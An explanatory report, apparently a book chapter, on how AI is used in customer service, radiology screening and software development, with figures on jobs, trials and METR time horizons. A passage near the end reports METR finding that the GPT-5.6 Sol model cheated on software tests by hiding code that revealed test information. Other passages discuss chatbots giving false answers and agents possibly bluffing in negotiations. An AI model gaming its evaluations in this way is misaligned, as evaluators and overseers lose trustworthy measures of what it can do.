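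With a 14% gain in issues resolved per hour, staff can resolve the same number of issues in about 12% fewer hours (1 / 1.14 ≈ 0.88). That is an ordinary improvement, though worth a lot to a company with thousands of support staff. If the number of calls stays the same, the company could use the gain to employ fewer people, so the survey's conclusion that AI in customer service complements people rather than replacing them doesn't quite follow.

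*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI help improved agents' interactions with customers but not the resolution of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the top agents. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because technical support for businesses involves longer and more complicated conversations, where good advice may add more. But the Alibaba result is a problem for anyone who trains a system on satisfaction ratings, because a rating given right after a chat could mostly measure how the chat felt, not whether the problem was solved.

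### Klarna's automation

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, had AI talk to customers directly. It announced the first results on February 27, 2024, a month after the launch, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* (2024) reproduces the announcement. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting the partnership behind the assistant, repeats the other claims:

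- It did the work of 700 full-time agents.
- Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.
- Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.
- Customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before.
- Klarna would make an extra $40 million in profit in 2024.

These numbers are hard to convert into jobs. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for roughly 2,600 people. A figure of 700 makes sense if human agents handle several chats at once, or if the assistant mostly got quick questions that a person would have answered in far less than 11 minutes. In the second case, comparing two minutes with 11 isn't fair.

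There is some reason to suspect the second explanation. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tried the assistant and found it "underwhelming". The assistant recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person, so he saw it as a filter in front of customer support. But he praised it for not making things up.

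The financial results were modest. When Klarna filed to list its shares in the United States, it said its AI assistant had saved $39 million in 2024, which The Information called "pitifully small". According to Fintech Takes, Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The drop was larger in the year before the assistant launched ($47 million) than in the year it launched ($37 million). Klarna may well have saved some of the $39 million compared with what a growing company would otherwise have spent, but its costs were already falling quickly.

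In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He wanted customers to always have the option of speaking to a human. The change was less dramatic than it sounded, because the new scheme started with two freelance agents and Klarna had never stopped using people. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the Bloomberg report, mentions "the few thousand human agents" working for outside contractors, whom the freelancers would eventually replace. In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said he expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. By September the company had over two dozen open positions, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

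Klarna also continued to automate. In November 2025, its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, said the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that customer service and operations still cost Klarna $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Revenue grew faster, rising 26% to $903 million according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025), so these costs fell from about 5.9% of revenue to 5.5%. Siemiatkowski had said in 2023 that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", and for a company with that ambition the saving was useful but small.

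Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and the assistant's trouble with complicated questions. Klarna said satisfaction hadn't dropped. Both could be true if most questions are simple and repetitive, because a few badly handled difficult cases would barely lower average satisfaction. Leggett expected AI to take over the simple questions completely and people to handle the rest.

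### Salesforce and the effect on jobs

Salesforce, a business software company that sells the same kind of AI support agent it uses, cut far more staff. Computing's *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support* reports that chief executive Marc Benioff reduced the support workforce from 9,000 to about 5,000 in 2025, and that AI was handling roughly half of customer conversations. Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, adds that the AI and the human agents had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with "nearly identical" customer scores. According to Fortune (2026), the AI had handled 3 million conversations after just over a year.

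The similar scores don't show that the AI is as good as a person, because it hands people the conversations that are complex, extremely urgent or call for judgment, so they are scored on harder work. This also makes the size of the cut a bit surprising. If the AI took the easier half of the conversations, the other half should have needed more than half of the staff's time, yet Salesforce cut 44% of the jobs. Perhaps AI tools also made the remaining agents faster, or Salesforce would have cut some of the jobs anyway. Benioff was trying to sell the product, so he had an obvious reason to credit it.

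Salesforce's experience may not be typical. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return and 16% had spread across the whole company.

Headcounts at individual companies are also a poor guide to employment in the occupation. Klarna (2026) reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 while its revenue grew by 104%. The headcount includes employees such as engineers and marketers, but not the contractors' staff who talk to Klarna's customers. Klarna also outsourced more of its operations during its lean years, which lowers headcount even if people still do the same amount of work. Conversely, when AI replaces contractors' staff, Klarna's headcount doesn't change. Investors seem to have understood this in 2024, when Klarna's announcement made shares in Teleperformance, a call center operator, fall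 steeply.

### Reliability over repeated attempts

Many customers bring a support system the same request, so a company needs to know whether the system handles that request correctly every time. An average success rate doesn't show this. τ-bench measures it by running each task repeatedly. A second language model plays the customer and follows a script that the system can't see. At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct outcome and checks that the system gave the customer the necessary information. The simulated customer words things differently on each run, so a system can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.

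Yao and colleagues' measure, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that two attempts both succeed is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

| Chance of success per attempt | All four succeed | All eight succeed |
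|---|---|---|
| 61% | 14% | 2% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |

To succeed on all eight attempts 90% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 98.7% per attempt.

In practice nobody knows the true chance for each task, so the researchers estimate it. They run a task *n* times, count *c* successes, and calculate

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of four, there are six possible pairs of runs and three of them contain only successes, so the estimate for two attempts is 50%.

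GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested. It succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was a little under 25% for the shop. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been quite reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others.

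For a company, a system that consistently fails on the same requests is much better than one that fails at random. If a system always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the other 10%, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%, and the company can learn to send the failing requests to a person. If the same number of failures is scattered over all the requests, the company doesn't know which conversations to hand over.

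Yao and colleagues also examined 36 failed conversations in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. For example, it picked the wrong lamp for a customer who wanted a dimmer one with an AC adapter. In 25%, it chose the wrong action, usually because it had misunderstood or ignored a rule, and in 19% it handled only part of the request.

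GPT-4o is an old model now, and its scores don't measure how reliable the systems of 2026 are. Researchers have also broadened the tests. A successor, τ2-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to take actions, as in real technical support, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). *CAST* (2026) uses a version called τ-trait, which adds telecom and telehealth and has customers with more varied behavior, so that an agent can't do well by handling only one kind of customer.

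### Failures outside the laboratory

Cold Takes listed four problems for early customer service systems: false information, dangerous advice, refusals to answer reasonable questions, and offensive replies. The best-documented case of false information is Air Canada's. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and he went to the airline's website to book a flight. A chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. He applied within a week. After months of emails, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

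Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot is part of the airline's website and the airline is responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. Press accounts often give the award as $880, which is the amount Moffatt asked for.

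Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Moffatt v. Air Canada may not be the example of a language model making things up that people often cite it as. The conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, and the answer could just as well have come from an outdated script. The legal conclusion is still useful because it doesn't depend on the technology. Moffatt is also a real example of a customer who had every reason to rate a false answer highly when it was given.

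Klarna's assistant had a mild version of the refusal problem. Passing a customer on to a person is a good response to a hard question if enough human staff are available. If a company cuts too many of these staff, the same behavior leaves customers with generic answers.

Karnofsky's four problems are all about what a system says, but a system that can place orders or issue refunds can also do the wrong thing while being perfectly polite. McDonald's tried an AI system at its drive-throughs for three years before giving up, and Ivanova reports that the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream order and put 260 Chicken McNuggets on another. Most of the errors in τ-bench are also of this kind. The test can miss rudeness, though, because an agent that insulted Mei Davis and then processed her return correctly could still get full marks.

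### Goals and length of the work

None of these failures is a reason to suspect that the agents have ambitious aims. According to Fortune, Salesforce initially wanted its agent to answer common questions, keep track of the conversation, and pass difficult or very urgent cases to a person. Within those limits, the customer decides what the conversation is for. Klarna's conversations last about two minutes, and τ-bench stops an agent after a total of 30 replies and tool uses. These agents are very close to what Karnofsky described, although their underlying models may be far more capable than his.

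The training now differs somewhat from his description. *MUA-RL*, for example, applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools over several turns with a user. The tasks it rewards are still short and end once the customer's problem is resolved.

But companies want these systems to do more. In 2025, Klarna was working on a financial assistant that Siemiatkowski hoped would eventually negotiate better interest rates and insurance premiums for customers. That is closer to Karnofsky's television assistant than to a system that answers questions about refunds, because it would have to bargain with another party, and bluffing might help it get a better deal.

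## Radiology

Radiology has the clearest examples of AI built for one task. A radiologist reads X-rays, CT scans and other medical images and writes a report for the doctor who asked for them. Most radiology AI reads one kind of image and looks for one or a few findings, such as bleeding in a CT scan of the head or a tumor in a mammogram (a breast X-ray). This software has no wider abilities for a customer to discover, unlike the language model behind a shop's chat window.

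### How the software works

A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. Developers collect thousands of scans and label each by whether a given finding is present, based on radiologists' judgments or, better, on a later biopsy. The model turns each grid into a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the finding is there. Training brings these estimates closer to the labels, and developers then check the model on scans it didn't train on.

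The company also has to decide how high the number must be before the software flags a scan. A lower cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. Specificity is especially important when a disease is rare. Suppose the software screens 1,000 women, 6 of whom have breast cancer, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It will flag about 5 women with cancer and 99 without, so about 95% of its alarms will be false.

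The model is scored on each scan separately, and its answer on one scan has no effect on the next, so this training doesn't reward planning. Karnofsky's claim about ambitious aims therefore fits this software even better than it fits his own example.

To sell the software in the United States, a company usually needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports that about 96% of AI devices get it through the 510(k) route. For this route, the company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, with the same intended use and no technical differences that raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. A low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market can take the De Novo route, and later companies can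 compare their devices with it. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which typically requires independent clinical evidence.

A company can therefore sell most of this software without showing that it makes patients healthier. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) cites a review of 691 devices, of which only 1.6% had data from a randomized trial and fewer than 1% had reported data on patients' health outcomes.

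In a hospital, the software receives a copy of each relevant scan and sends back a score, a mark on a suspicious spot, or a flag that moves the scan up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still opens the scan, decides whether the software is right, checks for problems the software isn't designed to detect, and signs the report.

### Authorized devices and their use

Radiology devices make up about 76% of the FDA's list of AI devices. The list had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for drug and device companies. RT Medical, a software vendor, counted 1,164 radiology devices among the 1,524 entries at the end of March, and adding the radiology decisions from the next three months gives about 1,230. There are fewer separate products than entries, because a new version of an old product can get its own entry. Lee and Youn found that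 radiology's share of new authorizations peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025. They also warn that a device's authorization does not mean it has been adopted.

About 30% of American radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). In a 2022 survey, 44% of 491 respondents said they were using AI imaging tools, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). The lower 2025 figure doesn't mean use has fallen, since the 2022 survey included hospital leaders and IT staff as well as radiologists.

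The United Kingdom has better data, because the head of every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. It found that 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% in 2024. The census also asked how each kind of tool had affected workloads over the previous year. The last two columns count only departments that use the tool.

| Use of AI | Departments using it | Report less work | Report more work |
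|---|---|---|---|
| Finding features on scans | 58% | 13% | 15% |
| Taking the images | 41% | 16% | 32% |
| Putting urgent scans first | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 0% |

The most common use of AI, finding features on scans, has made hardly any difference to overall workloads. Some of these tools were new, so their benefits may come later. Of the departments that brought in administrative help or gave tasks to other kinds of staff, 70% said productivity rose, compared with 28% of those that introduced AI.

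### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists work without harming patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it, according to Lund University.

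ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarizes earlier results in which radiologists in the AI group did 44% less screen reading and found 29% more cancers. Going from two readers to one for every woman would have cut the reading by 50%, so a 44% cut implies that about one mammogram in eight still had two readers. The saving depends on having a second reader to drop, and American screening generally uses only one.

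Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The final results therefore focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

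That is 12% fewer, but in groups of about 53,000 the difference is roughly 82 women against 93. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The researchers set out to show only that AI-supported screening isn't meaningfully worse, and they did.

The gain in sensitivity is clearer. Standard reading caught 73.8% of the cancers that turned up at screening or in the interval afterwards, according to epocrates. If standard screening found *D* cancers per 1,000 women, then

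*D* / (*D* + 1.76) = 0.738,

so *D* is about 5.0. Adding 29% gives about 6.4 for the AI group, and 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is a sensitivity of about 80%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers didn't come at the price of more false alarms.

AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding some of them early probably helped, since the women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers over the next two years, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

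### Hinton's forecast

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* recounts that he expected deep learning, the method behind this software, to do the job better than radiologists within five to ten years, a period that has now ended.

The number of American radiologists enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 (Imaging Technology News, 2024). CNN reports that the government projects 5% growth in radiology jobs from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

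Young doctors haven't followed Hinton's advice either. The economist Joshua Gans notes that American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025. In the UK, competition for training places rose from about four to one in 2013 to 11 to one in 2025, even though training takes nearly six years.

Hinton was clearly wrong about the need for radiologists. MASAI partly supports his view of AI's ability, because on one task a single radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it. It is harder to explain why results like that haven't reduced the number of jobs.

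### Why the jobs remained

One common explanation is that the software performs worse at new hospitals. A model might learn that images from portable X-ray machines tend to show sicker patients, because staff use those machines for people who can't leave their beds. This shortcut improves the model's score at the hospital where it was trained, but makes it less accurate at one that uses the machines differently. Gans also points out that many conditions have far too few reliably labeled images to train on.

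Radiologists' disappointment fits this explanation. Issue Number One cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said overall accuracy met their expectations. Breast radiologists had similar complaints, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. But these surveys don't show whether accuracy dropped or sales claims overstated it from the start. MASAI also shows that the software can work well in a real screening program, so poor performance in new places probably explains slow adoption better than it explains the profession's growth.

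A stronger explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. British consultants spend 48% of their time on it, including time spent reading with trainees, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. Another 16% goes to meetings where specialists discuss patients, and 10% to advising other doctors and checking their requests. If AI cut all scan reading by the 44% seen in MASAI, it would free about 21% of consultants' time, and the same staff could do about 27% more work. The UK would need about 47% more consultants to end its shortage.

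AI can reduce the number of radiologists where reading images makes up more of their work. iKang, a Chinese company, runs over 150 clinics for preventive check-ups and interprets 7–8 million images a year. Gong, Li and Liu (2026) describe in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* how iKang gave the first round of reading to AI and reduced its number of radiologists. By contrast, the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that treats many complicated cases, increased its radiology staff by 55% over the past decade. iKang is only one company, but its case suggests that routine reading by junior radiologists is the part of the profession most at risk.

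Liability also limits the savings. The radiologist who signs a report can expect to answer for its mistakes, and more than 38% of American radiologists have faced a malpractice suit. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology Without Replacing Radiologists*, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that AI will make some mistakes that people wouldn't, even where it is more reliable on average. Radiologists then have to find a few odd errors among many correct answers. One British radiologist said in the census that stroke software slows them down, because they have to check it, often conclude that it is wrong, and then explain this in the report.

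Doctors can check AI's work more quickly when it plans radiotherapy than when it looks for tumors. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 76% of cancer centers that use AI to plan radiotherapy say it reduces their workload. The software outlines tumors and organs, and a doctor corrects the outlines. Checking an outline is much quicker than drawing one, but a doctor has to read the scan to tell whether software has missed a tumor.

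American payment rules give hospitals another reason to hold back on using AI. From 2018 to 2023, radiologists billed Medicare for 83,392 AI services, and Medicare paid for 47.4% of them, according to Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. In 2023 alone, it paid for just under a third. About 91% of the paid services were for one use, estimating blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. These numbers exclude AI built into scanners. Payment rules can't be the main explanation, though, because British hospitals don't depend on Medicare and AI hasn't reduced their workloads either.

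### Cheaper reading and rising demand

Radiologists could stay busy even if AI made reading much faster, as long as doctors ordered enough extra scans. If AI cuts the reading time per scan by a share *r*, total reading time stays the same when the number of scans rises by *r* / (1 − *r*). A 10% cut requires 11% more scans, and a 44% cut requires 79% more. In the UK, the number of complex scans that need a radiologist grew by 5.9% a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, the number of scans would grow enough to offset a 44% cut in about ten years.

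So far, this growth seems to have come mainly from causes other than AI. The population is aging, clinical guidelines call for more imaging, and doctors order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. These causes would have kept radiologists busy even without AI, so rising employment isn't by itself evidence that cheaper reading creates demand.

Doctors seem to order more scans when scans are convenient. The number of CT scans ordered by British emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per person stayed stable. The health policy researcher Eric Christensen told Issue Number One that imaging can be "a diagnostic shortcut" for an emergency doctor without time for a full examination. AI may already be adding to demand by speeding up the scanners. Among British radiology departments that use AI to take images, those reporting more work outnumber those reporting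 less by two to one, and the Royal College of Radiologists suggests that faster scanning may produce more scans to read.

Extra demand for scans protects radiologists' jobs only as long as a person has to read them. If software could read scans alone, doubling their number would require more computing but no additional radiologists.

### General models

Radiologists may also have kept their jobs because each program checks for only a few conditions. A hospital would need a great many programs to cover everything a radiologist might notice in a chest scan. A general model that accepts images doesn't have this limit, because it can at least attempt any diagnosis.

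The general models of 2025 did badly on hard cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five leading models on 50 difficult cases through their ordinary chat websites. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and trainees 45%, while GPT-5, the best model, managed 30%. With only 50 cases, GPT-5's true rate on similar questions could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, so it was clearly worse than the radiologists but may not have been worse than the trainees. These models were built for general use but were still limited, because they were too unreliable for the job. The test is over a year old and can't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

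Medical products are also becoming less narrow. In 2026 the FDA cleared a tool from the company Aidoc for sorting urgent scans. The tool uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. In June the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to another Aidoc tool, which analyzes chest X-rays and writes reports, according to AuntMinnie (2026). The designation gives the tool priority in the FDA's review but doesn't authorize its sale.

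Tools like these make narrowness a weaker explanation, but radiologists still have to check the drafts. A radiologist can't tell from a well-written draft that it missed a fracture without looking at the X-ray. A general tool may save a lot of typing, but it will save much less image reading until hospitals trust it enough to send out some of its reports unchecked.

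## Software development

Programmers can often check AI's work much more easily than radiologists can, because a computer can test new code in seconds. This is a large part of why AI has advanced further in programming than in most other work.

### From completing lines to doing whole tasks

In 2021, AI coding tools mostly completed lines of code. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview that year, sent the code around a programmer's cursor to a language model and displayed the model's continuation in gray. The programmer accepted it with a keystroke or kept typing. The model never ran the code, so its suggestions were untested.

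Later tools let the model use a computer. A programmer describes a bug, and the model generates commands to open files, edit them and run the tests. An ordinary program carries out each command and returns the result. If a test fails, the model can use the error message to try again. With an interactive agent, the programmer watches and steps in. An autonomous agent works on its own copy of the project for minutes or hours, then submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that other people can inspect before it goes into the product.

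Some people now run several agents at once. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher at OpenAI came to run the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices itself, but agents would still be a lucrative product if customers spent a small fraction of that sum per programmer.

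### Why checkable work advanced fastest

To train an agent to fix bugs, an AI company can take a project in which somebody fixed a bug and wrote tests for it, undo the fix, and give the agent the broken version. The agent might make 16 attempts, of which four pass the tests. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps in those four more likely. Nobody has to read the code, so the company can repeat this with thousands of bugs for little more than the cost of the computing.

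Few other kinds of work can be scored as easily and quickly as software development. A customer's rating of an answer shows whether the customer liked it, which isn't quite the same as whether it was right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the harder example of choosing a new research direction, where success is difficult to define and slow to confirm.

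Tests also help after training, because an agent that runs them as it works can catch many of its own mistakes. A model that drafts a legal argument has no comparable automatic check.

The pattern of progress fits this explanation. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research institute Epoch AI, finds faster improvement on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check. Checkability may not be the whole explanation, because AI companies also chose to concentrate on these two fields, though they probably chose them largely because answers in them are easy to check.

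Tests catch only the faults they check for, so code can pass every test and still be slow, insecure, or so badly organized that the next programmer can't change it. Training that rewards a model only for passing tests doesn't discourage these faults.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in programming comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed describing a model by its time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

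METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

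An agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. (In the original study each model had about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction in brackets is 1 and *p* is one half.

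A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### The time horizon since 2022

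The first five values in the table come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The last value deserves less trust than the others because it comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information.

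| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to METR's chart) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Lee's figure of three hours for GPT-5 is higher than the 2 hours and 17 minutes above, probably because METR has since enlarged its set of tasks. This difference hardly matters on a chart that runs from seconds to days.

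Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Faisal puts the newer doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the seven-month rate and about tenfold a year at the 3.6-month rate.

The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 100 hours would both solve nearly all the tasks and get almost the same results. METR therefore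 labeled all values above 16 hours unreliable.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its usual setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would face. The Decoder reports that the model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR didn't consider either number a reliable measure of what the model could do.

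METR's November update to its tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The longer tasks should make a value of a week easier to believe than it would have been in May.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the logarithm of human time predicts difficulty well, except for a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes. The kink shouldn't affect the broad trend much, but it makes comparisons within that range less certain.

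### The gap between 50% and 80% success

An employer who needs dependable work will care more about the horizon at a higher success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only four hours at 80%. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, these two points fix the curve, with *b* equal to 1.

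| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |

The top row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler curve. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every stretch of a task, its success rate should halve each time the task grows by a fixed number of hours. An agent that completes half of 16-hour tasks would then complete 80% of tasks of about five hours and 99% of tasks of about 14 minutes. The two curves roughly agree that an agent that can sometimes do two days' work is dependable only on tasks that take minutes.

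An agent that succeeds 50% of the time is quite useful if good tests show which attempts failed, because a company can throw those away and run the agent again. It may be worse than having no agent if a person has to read everything to find the failures.

### Real tasks inside AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, and says that someone familiar with it could often work faster. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a normal day.

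OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers delegate to AI agents. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

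Naam calculates from such data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favor, and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is 33 times shorter than the horizon one would predict from the models' general test scores. Part of this gap comes from a difference in how task length is measured. Naam says an expert in a particular field might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would still leave a gap of about three to one.

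Naam concludes that the famous charts are wrong about the real world. That seems a bit strong, because OpenAI's figures also show success roughly doubling in seven months. But the charts shouldn't be used to predict how much of an employee's work an agent can take over.

### How much code AI writes

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. They trained a model to recognize AI-written Python functions and applied it to over 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers.

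Estimates of AI use vary greatly with what researchers count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests in public AI projects by the end of the period it studied, which is a minimum because people can use AI without leaving a trace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate", reports that AI-authored pull requests grew to about 90% of the total.

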